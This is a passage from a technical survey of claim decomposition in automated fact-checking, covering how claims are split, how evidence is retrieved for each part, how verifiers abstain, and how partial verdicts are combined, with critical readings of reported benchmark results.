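Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze propose DnDScore as a remedy. It gives the verifier both the short part and the version with context, and tells it to judge only the short part. In one example, the part is "He began his wrestling career", about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The version with context adds another wrestler's real name, so the verifier judged it false when given only that version. With DnDScore, the verifier used the context to identify the wrestler and accepted the part.

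On one collection of biographies, the average share of supported parts was 33.0% without context, 46.0% with context added after splitting, and 44.6% with context added before splitting. With DnDScore, it ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%. These differences show that the procedure greatly affects the measured share, but the paper does not compare the results with human labels, so they do not show which procedure is most accurate.

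The highest score, 61.5%, may be unreliable because the context in that version is the full rewritten sentence, which contains the statement being tested. The prompt introduces this context with "Given the following context", so a verifier might take it as true. In a closer comparison, adding context through DnDScore changed 16.5% of verdicts from false to true and only 0.5% from true to false. Many of these changes are probably right. For example, the statement that Prince Daniel belongs to the Swedish royal family failed until the context made clear which Prince Daniel it meant.

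### Questions that assume what they should test

A question can also presuppose part of the claim it is meant to check. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) uses the claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model might turn it into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which presupposes that a Bollywood film won an Oscar that year and that there were Oscars in 1928, although the first ceremony was in 1929.

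For the Curie claim, a bad question would be "In which two years did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in physics?" The passage contains two years next to the word "Nobel", so a model could answer "1903 and 1911" and wrongly mark the claim as confirmed. A better question is "In which fields did Marie Curie win Nobel Prizes?", which allows the answer that refutes the claim.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro add a step that rewrites each question without its presuppositions. The Oscar question becomes three: was there an Oscar in 1928; if so, did a Bollywood film win it; and if so, which one? A reasoning model then receives the claim, the evidence and the questions, and gives a verdict. Scored by another language model, the questions covered about 89% of the sub-claims in the WiCE data when o4-mini wrote them and 87% when the open model QwQ-32B did, so more than a tenth of the sub-claims had no question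 to test them.

The extra step had mixed effects. Compared with ordinary questions, it raised balanced accuracy by up to about one point on BioNLI, a set of biomedical claims. On the WiCE data, it raised the score with one verification prompt, from 81.7% to 82.3%, but lowered it with the other two, in one case from 78.2% to 76.4%. The paper nonetheless describes the improvement as consistent. Its authors also did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. The Oscar example shows a real type of failure, but these results don't establish that the rewriting step reliably prevents it.

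### Four kinds of splitting error

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Hu and colleagues read cases in which a system had judged the whole text correctly but reached the wrong verdict after splitting it. They sorted the errors into four types, illustrated here with the Curie claim:

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context | The parts lose a key detail or a logical relationship. | "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics" replaces the statement about two physics prizes. |
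| Ambiguity | A part contains a pronoun, an incomplete name or a vague reference. | "Both prizes were in physics." |
| Over-splitting | The parts repeat each other or break simple facts into fragments. | "Marie Curie was born." "Marie Curie was born somewhere." "Warsaw is a place." |
| Altered meaning | A part adds or changes information. | "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes for work she did in Warsaw." |

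The third part of the better Curie split is ambiguous on its own, because "both prizes" depends on the part before it. Rewording it as "Both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics" would fix that.

Hu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check a larger sample for these errors. The FActScore prompt produced far more over-splitting, while the VeriScore prompt more often omitted context. That prompt keeps only verifiable statements, so it can discard details that those statements need. Ambiguity also became more common when the FActScore prompt split claims that were already short.

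If these errors cause wrong verdicts, fixing them should help. Hu and colleagues tested this by having a model review each split for the four errors and revise it. GPT-4o-mini then judged the parts, with these effects on balanced accuracy:

| Texts | Prompt | Original split | Revised split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political claims (ClaimDecomp) | VeriScore | 59.37% | 59.91% |
| Political claims (ClaimDecomp) | FActScore | 58.06% | 58.56% |
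| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | VeriScore | 67.28% | 68.30% |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | FActScore | 57.86% | 66.95% |
| Bing Chat answers | VeriScore | 54.20% | 55.20% |
| Bing Chat answers | FActScore | 49.93% | 56.72% |

All six scores rose, but four rose by only about a point or less. Both large gains came from FActScore splits of longer answers, where over-splitting was worst. On FELM, checking each answer whole was 65.28% accurate; the FActScore prompt scored well below that before the review and slightly above it afterward. Reviewing a split therefore seems most useful for correcting over-splitting, so it helps less when the prompt splits less aggressively.

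A review can also introduce errors. *CREDENCE* can have the language model repair a split, but in about 4% of cases on one benchmark, the repair left a larger share of compound claims than before. In one case, the original split correctly separated the claim that a vaccine was tested on 3,200 volunteers from the claim that it reduced symptoms by 35%, and the repair joined them again with "which was tested on". The system therefore uses the model for repairs only if grammatical rules have failed to fix the split.

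The rules worked best on a benchmark whose creators had used the same logic for splitting at conjunctions. On its social media sentences, the rules cut the share of compound claims in Qwen3-8B's output from 8.7% to 4.0%. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split by hand, the share stayed at 6.6%.

### Scoring a split

Most measures of split quality capture soundness better than completeness. DecompScore, introduced by Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, is the average number of parts per text that a language model judges to be supported by the original sentence. Invented parts don't add to the score, and splitting more finely raises it, on the assumption that more supported parts mean better coverage.

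That assumption fails for the Curie claim. Each of the two splits at the start of this section has three parts that a judge would probably accept, so both would score 3, although only one lets a checker find the error. Adding "Marie Curie was born" would raise either score to 4. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues recommend looking at the parts as well as the score, and say that the ideal number of parts for a given text is hard to determine. Their method, which follows ideas from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, breaks sentences into single properties and relations between two things. It scored highest, at 42.3, which is to be expected because the measure counts parts.

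*DNDSCORE* reports DecompScore as a percentage instead. Between 95.7% and 96.8% of the parts followed from the original, regardless of whether splitting or adding context came first. This percentage measures soundness directly and shows that splitting with modern prompts seldom adds much unsupported content, but it doesn't measure what the splitting leaves out.

Comparing a split with a reference split can, in principle, reveal omissions. *CREDENCE* represents each part as a vector and compares the vectors. For precision, it averages each part's similarity to its closest match in the reference. For recall, it averages each reference part's similarity to its closest match in the split. The final score combines precision and recall. But sentences with different meanings can have similar vectors. According to the paper, "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution"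 can have a similarity of about 0.94 out of 1. A split that left out one of these facts could therefore lose very little recall.

People can judge completeness more directly. Magomere and colleagues had three of the paper's co-authors rate splits of 25 model responses without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore scored well on completeness but close to zero on uniqueness, because its parts overlapped so much. Some parts were trivial, such as the statement that 12 February 2025 is a date.

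The most practical way to compare splits is to see which one leads a verifier to better verdicts. With Qwen3-8B as both splitter and verifier, *CREDENCE* reports accuracy 1 to 22 points higher with its own splits than with FActScore's on all five data sets. It also reports gains over checking claims unsplit, from 0.2 points on FEVER to 25.8 points on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

The SciFact result calls for some caution. Accuracy without splitting was 54.1%, a very weak baseline given that always choosing the more common label would have scored about 66%. Only 12% of the claims join separate assertions with a conjunction, so separating assertions probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The paper also describes its rule for the final verdict in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. The Curie claim has two true parts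 and one false part, so a majority vote would give the wrong answer even if the claim were split perfectly.

### Trained decomposers

A prompt sets the size of the parts without regard to the verifier that will check them. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to fit the parts to the verifier. The decomposer tries different splits, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely.

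*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* introduced an early version, DyDecomp, in 2025. DyDecomp measures the size of a claim by its atomicity, which is log₂ of the number of facts in it, so one fact gives 0, two give 1 and four give 2. It learns when to split a claim further, using the verifier's confidence as its reward, while the model that writes the parts stays the same. For claims with an atomicity of 1 or 2, this raised confidence by 0.07 on average over four other methods, and raised accuracy by 0.12 on the subset from the search engine Perplexity. Confidence is a risky target, though, because a verifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

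DAD, from 2026, trains the decomposer itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It first learns from 13,700 splits written by a Llama model about fifty times larger. Reinforcement learning on 2,300 further examples then uses the sum of three rewards, for correct formatting, for the quality of the parts as judged by another language model, and for helping the verifier. If p̄ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier assigns to the parts, and ℓ is 1 for a supported text and 0 for an unsupported one, the verifier reward is

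1 − (p̄ − ℓ)²

Suppose the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 to the three parts of a Curie split. Their geometric mean is about 0.36, and since the claim is false, the reward is about 0.87. If the split leaves out the error and all three parts get 0.95, the reward falls to about 0.10. Training therefore penalises an incomplete split of a false claim without a separate test of completeness.

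Averages over six sets of texts show that both very coarse and very fine splits did badly:

| Method | Parts per text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.66 | 65.91% |
| DAD prompt without training | 7.75 | 69.17% |
| DAD | 8.14 | 71.75% |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.76% |
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.51% |

The number of parts depends heavily on the text. DAD produced about 2.4 parts for a single sentence from a biography and 30.7 for a Bing Chat answer.

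DyDecomp's low number of parts hurt its results on the Bing Chat answers, where the verifier recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues suggest that large parts mix true and false statements, so a search is less likely to find evidence against the false ones. But they ran DyDecomp with its original verifier, a general Llama model, and the other methods with the specialised MiniCheck, so some of the gap may come from the verifier.

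DAD's average gain over the same prompt without training comes entirely from the four sets of biographies, the kind of text used in its reinforcement learning. Training lowered macro F1 from 68.6% to 67.2% on FELM and from 60.0% to 59.2% on Bing Chat. When Magomere and colleagues used only the formatting and verifier rewards, the model wrote fewer parts and did even worse on FELM, at 64.9%. The reward for the quality of the parts seems to limit how closely the decomposer adapts to one verifier and one kind of text.

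DecomposeRL, by Roy Dipta and colleagues, trains a single 7-billion-parameter model to write questions, answer them from the evidence and give the verdict. One of its seven rewards favours a number of questions close to that in a reference split, which averages 2.63 per claim. Another tests completeness by asking a judge to reach the correct verdict from only the claim and the answers. If the model asked only how many Nobel Prizes Curie won and whether she won one in physics, the judge would probably wrongly accept the claim, and the model would not get this reward.

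A further reward measures whether each question is necessary. The judge gives a verdict with all the answers and then again with one removed:

| With the answer | Without the answer | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | +1 |
| correct | correct | +½ |
| wrong | wrong | 0 |
| wrong | correct | −1 |

The reward for the whole set is the lowest score among its questions, so one misleading question lowers the reward even if the others are good. For the Curie claim, the question about the fields of her prizes would score +1, because the judge needs the answer to reject the claim. The question about her birthplace would score only +½, because the claim is false wherever she was born. This scoring suits a system whose aim is a correct verdict, but someone who wants to know which parts of the claim are true still needs the birthplace question.

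DecomposeRL reached an average balanced accuracy of 86.3% on nine data sets related to its training data, compared with 83.7% for the same model before training, when it gave verdicts directly. On two other data sets, DecomposeRL averaged 69.8% and the original model 63.7%, but ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached 68.5%. The paper calls these two sets out-of-domain, but its list of training sources includes 1,069 claims from one of them, LLM-AggreFact. The main comparison also lacks a version of the model trained on the same claims to answer without questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at giving verdicts and not from better splitting.

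## Finding evidence for each part

After splitting a claim, a system has to choose which evidence the verifier sees with each part. It can repeat all the evidence E for every sub-claim, or match each sub-claim sᵢ with its own passages Eᵢ:

repeated evidence: (s₁, E), (s₂, E), …, (sₙ, E)

matched evidence: (s₁, E₁), (s₂, E₂), …, (sₙ, Eₙ)

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, illustrate matching with a tweet about the Germanwings crash of March 2015. According to the tweet, a jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Annotators matched its four sub-claims with news reports:

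| Sub-claim | What the matched passage reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A Lufthansa Germanwings Airbus jet has crashed. | A French minister said that nobody survived the crash. | true |
| The jet was carrying 148 people. | The plane had 144 passengers and six crew. | false |
| The crash occurred in southern France. | The plane crashed in a remote part of southern France. | true |
| The jet was en route from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. | The plane was flying between these two cities. | true |

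With repeated evidence, the verifier would get the full set of overlapping news reports four times. It would have to pick out the number of people on board from text that also describes debris and rescue helicopters. Matching removes that search, but the verifier then depends on which passages are chosen. If none of them gives the number on board, the verifier can't find the error.

### A test with evidence marked by hand

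Akhter and colleagues compared the two set-ups with checking the whole claim at once. They started from PHEME, a collection of rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, and kept the claims that seemed to combine several facts. GPT-3.5 split these into sub-claims, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The final set had 399 claims and 1,169 sub-claims.

The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event. Three doctoral students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the fewest sentences needed to justify the label. Their agreement on the labels, corrected for chance, was 0.81 on Bennett's S. They agreed less on which sentences to mark, with pairs of annotators scoring about 0.40 to 0.48 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording. So a sub-claim often has more than one reasonable set of supporting sentences.

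Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, then judged whether each claim was true or false. The researchers dropped the claims whose own label was "unverified", which by the paper's percentages leaves 274. The macro F1 scores were:

| | With correct sub-claim labels | Without sub-claim labels | With predicted labels (smaller test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | – | 0.564 | – |
| Sub-claims, repeated evidence | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.434 |
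| Sub-claims, matched evidence | 0.627 | 0.549 | 0.596 |

In the paper's main result, the score rose from 0.564 for the whole claim to 0.627 with matched evidence, a statistically significant gain. The smaller gain with repeated evidence, to 0.587, was not significant in the same test (p = 0.12). But in both split conditions the model also received the correct label for every sub-claim, which it didn't have when checking the whole claim and wouldn't have in a real system.

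Removing the labels reverses the order. Matched evidence drops to 0.549, below the whole-claim check, while repeated evidence barely changes. Matching alone did not help on these rumours. Akhter and colleagues suggest that without labels the model struggles to combine the fine-grained evidence. Gaps in the evidence may also contribute, since about a third of the sub-claims were unverified and the annotators may have found nothing to mark for many of them. A model given only the marked sentences also lacks the rest of the report, which might have helped it judge the whole claim.

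The last column is closer to practice because Qwen3-14B labelled each sub-claim itself, using all the claim's evidence. It reached a macro F1 of 0.569 over the three labels. It then used these labels to judge the claims, scoring 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. The gap is large, but the test set had only 240 sub-claims, and the published percentages imply 78 claims, of which 55 were true or false. The 0.596 also can't be compared directly with the 0.564 for whole claims, which comes from the full data set.

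Two other differences could have widened the gap. The researchers warned the model not to trust the sub-claim labels blindly in the prompt for matched evidence, but not in the one for repeated evidence. This warning matters most when many labels are wrong. Repetition also made the prompts much longer, and the researchers cut off anything beyond 40,960 tokens. Even with predicted labels, the matched passages were the ones people had marked, so the experiment does not show how well automatic matching would work.

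### Repeating the same evidence

Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence, without sub-claim labels, on two data sets that have no hand-marked passages. They used 1,181 complex claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, with 6 to 10 sources per claim. Splitting these claims lowered macro F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, with one source each, macro F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725, but the drop was not significant.

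These falls fit the view that splitting a claim needs matched evidence, but they don't establish it, because neither data set allowed a test with matched evidence. On the rumours, the same set-up had scored slightly above the whole-claim check. Part of the fall on MMM-Fact may be due to longer prompts, since the prompt repeated up to ten sources for each sub-claim. Giving the evidence once, followed by the list of sub-claims, would have helped to separate the effect of splitting from that of repetition.

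Using the same evidence to check every part of a claim can also lower performance only slightly. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, split claims into short factual statements with optional details such as dates, and checked each statement against the evidence supplied for the claim. With Qwen3.5-397B, F1 was 85.9% for the split claims and 86.2% for the whole ones. The gap was wider with the smaller Qwen3.5-122B, at 83.5% for the split claims and 87.6% for the whole ones. The paper notes that supplying the evidence favours the whole-claim check, because splitting then cannot improve the search.

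When the evidence is one long document, a system can find the relevant passages without annotators. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) does this for summaries, using HHEM, a small classifier that scores how consistent a text is with its source. Scoring each summary whole caught only 32.2% of the hallucinated ones, because the correct sentences kept the overall score high. Splitting each summary into segments, retrieving source text for each segment, and rejecting the summary if any segment scored badly caught 54.4%.

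More correct summaries failed as well, with the share that passed falling from 79.4% to 69.0%, but overall accuracy still rose from 55.8% to 61.7%. Part of both changes probably comes from the rejection rule, since every extra segment is another chance to reject the summary. On short answers to questions, which contain less correct text to obscure an error, combining retrieval with HHEM caught fewer hallucinations than HHEM alone (54.1% against 67.2%).

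### Searching for each part

When nobody supplies the evidence, the system has to search for it. It turns each sub-claim into a query, and a retriever ranks the passages in a collection by how well they match it. Lexical retrievers such as TF-IDF compare words, while dense retrievers such as Contriever compare vectors that represent meaning. A second model may reorder the results before the system keeps the best few.

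An ambiguous sub-claim such as "Both prizes were in physics" makes a poor query. The checklist that Magomere and colleagues use to judge splits includes whether each sub-claim is enough by itself to find the right evidence.

After searching for evidence on each sub-claim, the system can judge each one with its own passages, or pool all the passages and judge the original claim once. The main recent tests of searching by sub-claim use pooling. They show whether narrow queries find better evidence, but give little indication of whether judging each sub-claim with its own passages makes a verifier more accurate.

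V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, compared several kinds of queries on real claims involving numbers or dates. Their collection holds about 165,700 pieces of evidence and excludes fact-checking sites. For each claim, a filter also removed anything published after the claim. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model, much smaller than current language models, judged the whole claim from the top three results. Recall here is the share of the relevant evidence that the search found:

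| Queries | Recall, top 10 | Recall, top 100 | Macro F1 of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | 0.32 | 0.51 | 55.3% |
| ClaimDecomp (explicit and implied questions) | 0.32 | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| ProgramFC | 0.31 | 0.52 | 56.6% |
| QGen (a small model trained to write queries) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 57.3% |
| Queries based on fact-checkers' written justifications | 0.54 | 0.82 | 58.9% |

Ordinary splitting did not improve the top ten results. The large gain came from queries written using the fact-checker's justification, which would not exist for a new claim. That gain is also partly circular, because the researchers had used the same queries to collect the evidence they counted as relevant.

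The verdicts also improved less than the retrieval did. With the best queries, recall in the top ten rose by 22 percentage points, while macro F1 rose by less than four. V and colleagues attribute this mainly to the verifier's poor handling of numbers. With the realistic queries, the clearest improvement was on claims that are partly true and partly false, where F1 rose from 31.0% for whole-claim queries to about 36–37%. Narrow queries are more likely to find evidence both for and against such a claim. But a version of the classifier given no evidence scored 47.4% on the same class, so the improvement may be a poor measure of how well the verifier used the retrieved evidence.

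### Rewriting a query after a failed search

Sometimes a sub-claim lacks the words needed to find its evidence. *SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that *Sons and Lovers* was its author's third novel, which doesn't name the author. A first search finds a passage about the book that names D. H. Lawrence. A second search using his name then finds a passage that calls it his third published novel.

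SUCEA splits the claim, searches for each part, rewrites the parts using the passages it found, and searches again. A language model then selects the best passages from all the searches and judges the original claim. It's important to judge the original because the rewriting step may correct the error that the system should catch. For example, it might turn "Marie Curie won both her Nobel Prizes in physics" into "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry". The second sentence is a good search query, but checking it would not reveal the error in the first.

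On 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, which players of an online game wrote to deceive each other, SUCEA raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini from 67.5% to 75.0% with the dense retriever. The share of claims with at least one relevant passage in the top ten shows what each step contributed:

| | Dense retriever | Lexical retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 47.5% | 23.5% |
| Splitting only | 53.0% | 26.0% |
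| Rewriting only | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 54.0% | 33.5% |

Either step alone gave most of the gain with the dense retriever, but with the lexical retriever nearly all of the gain came from rewriting, which supplies the words a lexical retriever needs. One percentage point is only two claims here, so the small differences mean little.

Liu and colleagues also read 50 cases in which the lexical version had failed. Some sub-claims were so small that searching for them returned irrelevant passages. In other cases, the model added facts from memory that misdirected the search, or copied too much of the retrieved text into the query. In a separate sample of 50 rewrites, 6% contained hallucinations even though the model was prompted to rely on the evidence. Rewriting can therefore improve the search but also introduce false statements.

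The system did worse on WiCE, whose claims come from Wikipedia and often need several pieces of evidence. Accuracy rose from 33.7% to 39.0%, but 60% of the test claims were labeled "partially supported", so always giving that answer would have been more accurate.

In a newer test, searching with several questions had almost no benefit. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model wrote up to three questions about each of 293 claims, searched for each question, and ran follow-up searches for those left unanswered. Compared with one search using the whole claim, this raised the number of Wikipedia claims with complete evidence from 109 to 112 out of 128. It corrected 18 verdicts but made 16 correct ones wrong, and it used about 4.6 model calls per claim instead of one.

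Some of the passages found by the extra searches may never have reached the judge. It saw at most eight passages, which a reranker chose by how well they matched the original claim. The paper illustrates the problem with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France." Checking it takes one passage showing that Mira founded Acme, another that Mira was born in Alder, and a third that Alder is in France. The third has little in common with the claim, so a system could find it and still drop it.

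Another version of the system inserted each answer, such as Mira's name, into the next question, much as ProgramFC does. In a test with small collections of selected evidence, it was 14 to 23 points less accurate than a single search. Part of the gap came from the scoring, which counted a whole check as wrong if an intermediate step failed.

### When the verifier abstains

Even a good search leaves some sub-claims without enough evidence. A verifier can then guess or abstain by answering "unverified". If one refuted sub-claim is enough to refute the whole claim, a verifier that wrongly guesses that the Germanwings jet did not crash in southern France will refute the whole claim, whatever it finds about the other parts. If it abstains on that sub-claim, the verdict depends on the other parts.

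Akhter and colleagues compared sub-claim labels from Qwen3-14B with those from a graph neural network, a smaller model that they trained on the links between tweets and news reports. The network abstained on 35.0% of the test sub-claims and Qwen on 15.8%. The network also scored lower on sub-claims, with a macro F1 of 0.458 against Qwen's 0.569. But when Qwen classified whole claims with matched evidence, it scored almost as well using the network's labels (0.584) as using its own (0.596).

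The paper attributes this to how rarely the network called sub-claims false. Qwen called 24.2% of them false, and only about a quarter of those labels were right. The network called just 5.4% false, so fewer of its labels could wrongly count against a claim in the final judgement. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because scores with the network's labels had a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs, and both sets of labels led to equally poor results with repeated evidence.

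Caution also makes a verifier miss errors. The network found only 3.9% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31.4% for Qwen. The exact rates are doubtful, because they imply 51 false sub-claims in the test set, while the paper's label distribution implies about 21. A verifier that abstains on "Both of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics" misses the only error in the claim.

A judge sometimes abstains even when no evidence is missing, and more searching would not fix those cases. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the judge abstained on 15 claims even though it had all the reference evidence and the correct answer was "supported" or "refuted". For example, one passage described a film as science fiction, but the judge did not treat this as refuting the claim that it was a horror film.

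More evidence can also make a verifier too confident. The same study included 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". The system labelled 49 of them correctly when it used a small store of evidence that had nothing on the subject of most of these claims. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it labelled only 14 correctly and usually answered "supported" or "refuted" instead. The researchers did not check whether the new passages justified some of these answers. Still, searching for every sub-claim brings in more related text, so the verifier has to distinguish passages that settle a claim from those that are only on the same subject.

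A system can also abstain on the whole claim when its confidence in the parts is low. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, split scientific claims and questions into conditions and used a separate model to estimate the probability that the evidence supports or contradicts each one. The confidence in the whole answer is

confidence = max |P(supported) − P(contradicted)|

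where the maximum is over the conditions that the answer depends on. On SciFact, answering only the 80% of claims with the highest confidence reduced the error rate from about 60% to 51%. But a version that ignored the evidence and always abstained was 100% accurate, which is possible only if every claim in the sample had the label "not enough information". The sample therefore cannot show how many refutations the system would miss.

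On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the same filter slightly increased the error rate for all six language models tested. This may be partly because the formula takes the highest confidence among the conditions. If a claim covers Marie Curie's birthplace and her prizes, and a passage confirms that she was born in Warsaw but doesn't mention the prizes, the system would be very confident about the whole claim. Using the lowest value instead would make it abstain until it had clear evidence on every part.

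## Combining the partial verdicts

Once the verifier has judged each part, an aggregation rule turns the results into one verdict on the claim. The choice of rule can reverse the verdict. Suppose a claim has four parts with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and anything above 0.5 counts as supported:

| Rule | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All parts must hold | Whether every part is supported | reject |
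| Lowest score | Support for the weakest part | 0.3, reject |
| Harmonic mean | Average support, with extra weight on weak parts | 0.6, accept |
| Arithmetic mean | Average support | 0.75, accept |
| Share of parts supported | How much of the claim is supported | 3 of 4 |
| Logical program | Whether a formula built from the parts is true | depends on the formula |
| A model that reads the partial verdicts | The model's overall judgement | not fixed |

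The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, here 4 / (3/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.6.

### Strict rules and averages

The all-must-hold rule follows from the meaning of "and". Eliav and colleagues use a version with three labels. A claim is entailed if the source entails every part, contradicted if the source contradicts at least one, and neutral otherwise. Magomere and colleagues use the two-label version. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025), a system for checking summaries, also uses the two-label version but first discards opinions and other unverifiable parts. Discarding a part has the same effect on the verdict as finding support for it.

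Taking the lowest score applies the same rule to numbers. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *WICE* that this method is quite sensitive to mistakes by the verifier or the decomposer, since one wrongly low score is enough to reject a claim. They chose the harmonic mean as a compromise between the lowest score and the arithmetic mean, and Hu and colleagues adopted it with a threshold of 0.5.

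The harmonic mean becomes less sensitive to a single weak part as the number of parts in a claim grows. If the other parts all score 0.9, the weak part of a four-part claim has to score below about 0.21 to bring the harmonic mean under a threshold of 0.5. In a ten-part claim, it has to score below 0.10. With the arithmetic mean, the four-part claim passes even if the weak part scores 0, because the average is still 0.675. A higher threshold would change these results, so a rule and its threshold have to be chosen together.

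### Formulas, votes and arguments

All of these rules ignore how the claim joins its parts. "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910 or 1911" is true, but a system that makes each year a separate part and requires both to be true would reject it. In *TRUST Agents* (2026), the decomposer returns the parts and a logical formula that joins them. "And" requires all the parts it joins to be true, "or" requires at least one, and "not" reverses a verdict. An uncertain part can make the whole claim uncertain, depending on the formula.

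The system translates "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", which is true whenever A is false. Few fact-checkers would accept the claim "If Curie was born in Paris, she won a Nobel Prize in medicine", but this translation makes it true because she was born in Warsaw.

If the system can't read the formula, it falls back on a majority vote over the parts, which can accept a claim with a false part. Voting makes more sense for repeated attempts at the same question. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses voting this way for claims about numbers. Its system groups several reasoning traces by verdict and picks the verdict whose best five traces score highest, with a small bonus for the number of traces.

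Formal logic works best when the claim is itself arithmetic. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims against filed data with a logical solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. But a solver's guarantee covers only the formula it receives, so if the sentence is translated incorrectly, the result is what the survey calls a "confidently wrong certificate".

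A language model can also combine the verdicts. Reasoning models seem able to apply a simple rule when told to. Eliav and colleagues read 80 responses in which DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview followed the all-must-hold instructions, and found no errors in how the models combined the verdicts. Akhter and colleagues instead had the model judge the claim using its text, its parts, their evidence and any labels. The model can then account for a relationship that was lost in the split, but it can also overrule a correct partial verdict. Akhter and colleagues left a comparison with fixed rules to future work.

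Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, replace the parts with arguments for and against the claim. A judge model compares opposing arguments in pairs, which helps set their strengths. With one argument on each side, of strengths s and a, and a starting score t for the claim, the final score is

t + (s − a) × (1 − t) if s is at least a

t − (a − s) × t if a is greater

If t is 0.5, s is 0.8 and a is 0.4, the claim scores 0.7 and passes. This method suits questions that require weighing reasons better than it suits lists of facts, because strong evidence that Curie was born in Warsaw should not offset an error about her prizes.

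### Rules compared on the same data

*SummaC* (2021) compares simple rules for detecting errors in news summaries. Its verifier scores every summary sentence against every source sentence. One rule combines the scores across the source sentences, giving each summary sentence a single score, and another combines those into a score for the summary. The balanced accuracies were:

| Across source sentences | Lowest score across summary sentences | Mean | Highest |
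|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 53.1% | 55.7% | 57.4% |
| Mean | 60.5% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| Highest score | 68.8% | 72.1% | 69.1% |

The rule for combining scores across source sentences made the larger difference. Taking the highest score works well because one source sentence can be enough to support a statement, and most of the others are about something else.

Averaging the scores of a summary's sentences beat taking the lowest score by 3.3 points, even though the lowest score is closer to the logical definition of a supported summary. This is probably because the verifier's mistakes affect the lowest score more, in which case a more accurate verifier would narrow the gap. Oddly, taking the highest score did about as well as taking the lowest, even though it ignores every sentence but the best-scoring one. The summaries usually had three sentences or fewer, and all three rules give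 the same result for a single sentence.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) also scored pieces of evidence rather than parts of a claim. It tested three ways of judging a scientific claim from five retrieved sentences. Weighting each sentence by its relevance gave a macro F1 of 0.724, taking the strongest support and strongest contradiction gave 0.645, and using only the top sentence gave 0.571. The weighted version left out the "neutral" scores, so four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one that settled the claim.

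### How errors multiply

Suppose a verifier accepts true parts 95% of the time and catches false parts 85% of the time, and its mistakes on different parts are independent. If a claim has n parts and all of them must hold, then

chance of accepting a wholly true claim = 0.95ⁿ

chance of rejecting a claim with one false part = 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.15

A wholly true claim with five parts passes 77% of the time. If one part is false, the claim passes only if the verifier misses that part and accepts the other four, which happens 12% of the time.

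| Parts | True claim accepted | Claim with one false part rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 91% | 75% |
| 30 | 21% | 97% | 59% |

A model that judges a five-part claim as a whole therefore does better than combining verdicts on its parts if the model's balanced accuracy is above about 83%, even though the verifier reaches 90% on single parts. To pass 95% of true five-part claims, the verifier would have to accept about 99% of true parts. With 30 parts, the rule rejects 79% of entirely true texts, which is another reason to report a percentage for long biographies.

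Some of the correct rejections happen for the wrong reason. In about 3% of checks on a five-part claim with one false part, the verifier misses the false part but rejects a true one. In another 16%, it catches the false part but also rejects at least one true part. It rejects only the false part in 69% of checks, which matters if a person or another model will use the partial verdicts to correct the text.

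False alarms are a bigger problem when most claims are true. If 10 of 100 five-part claims each contain one false part, this verifier would reject about 9 of the 10 false claims and about 20 of the 90 true ones.

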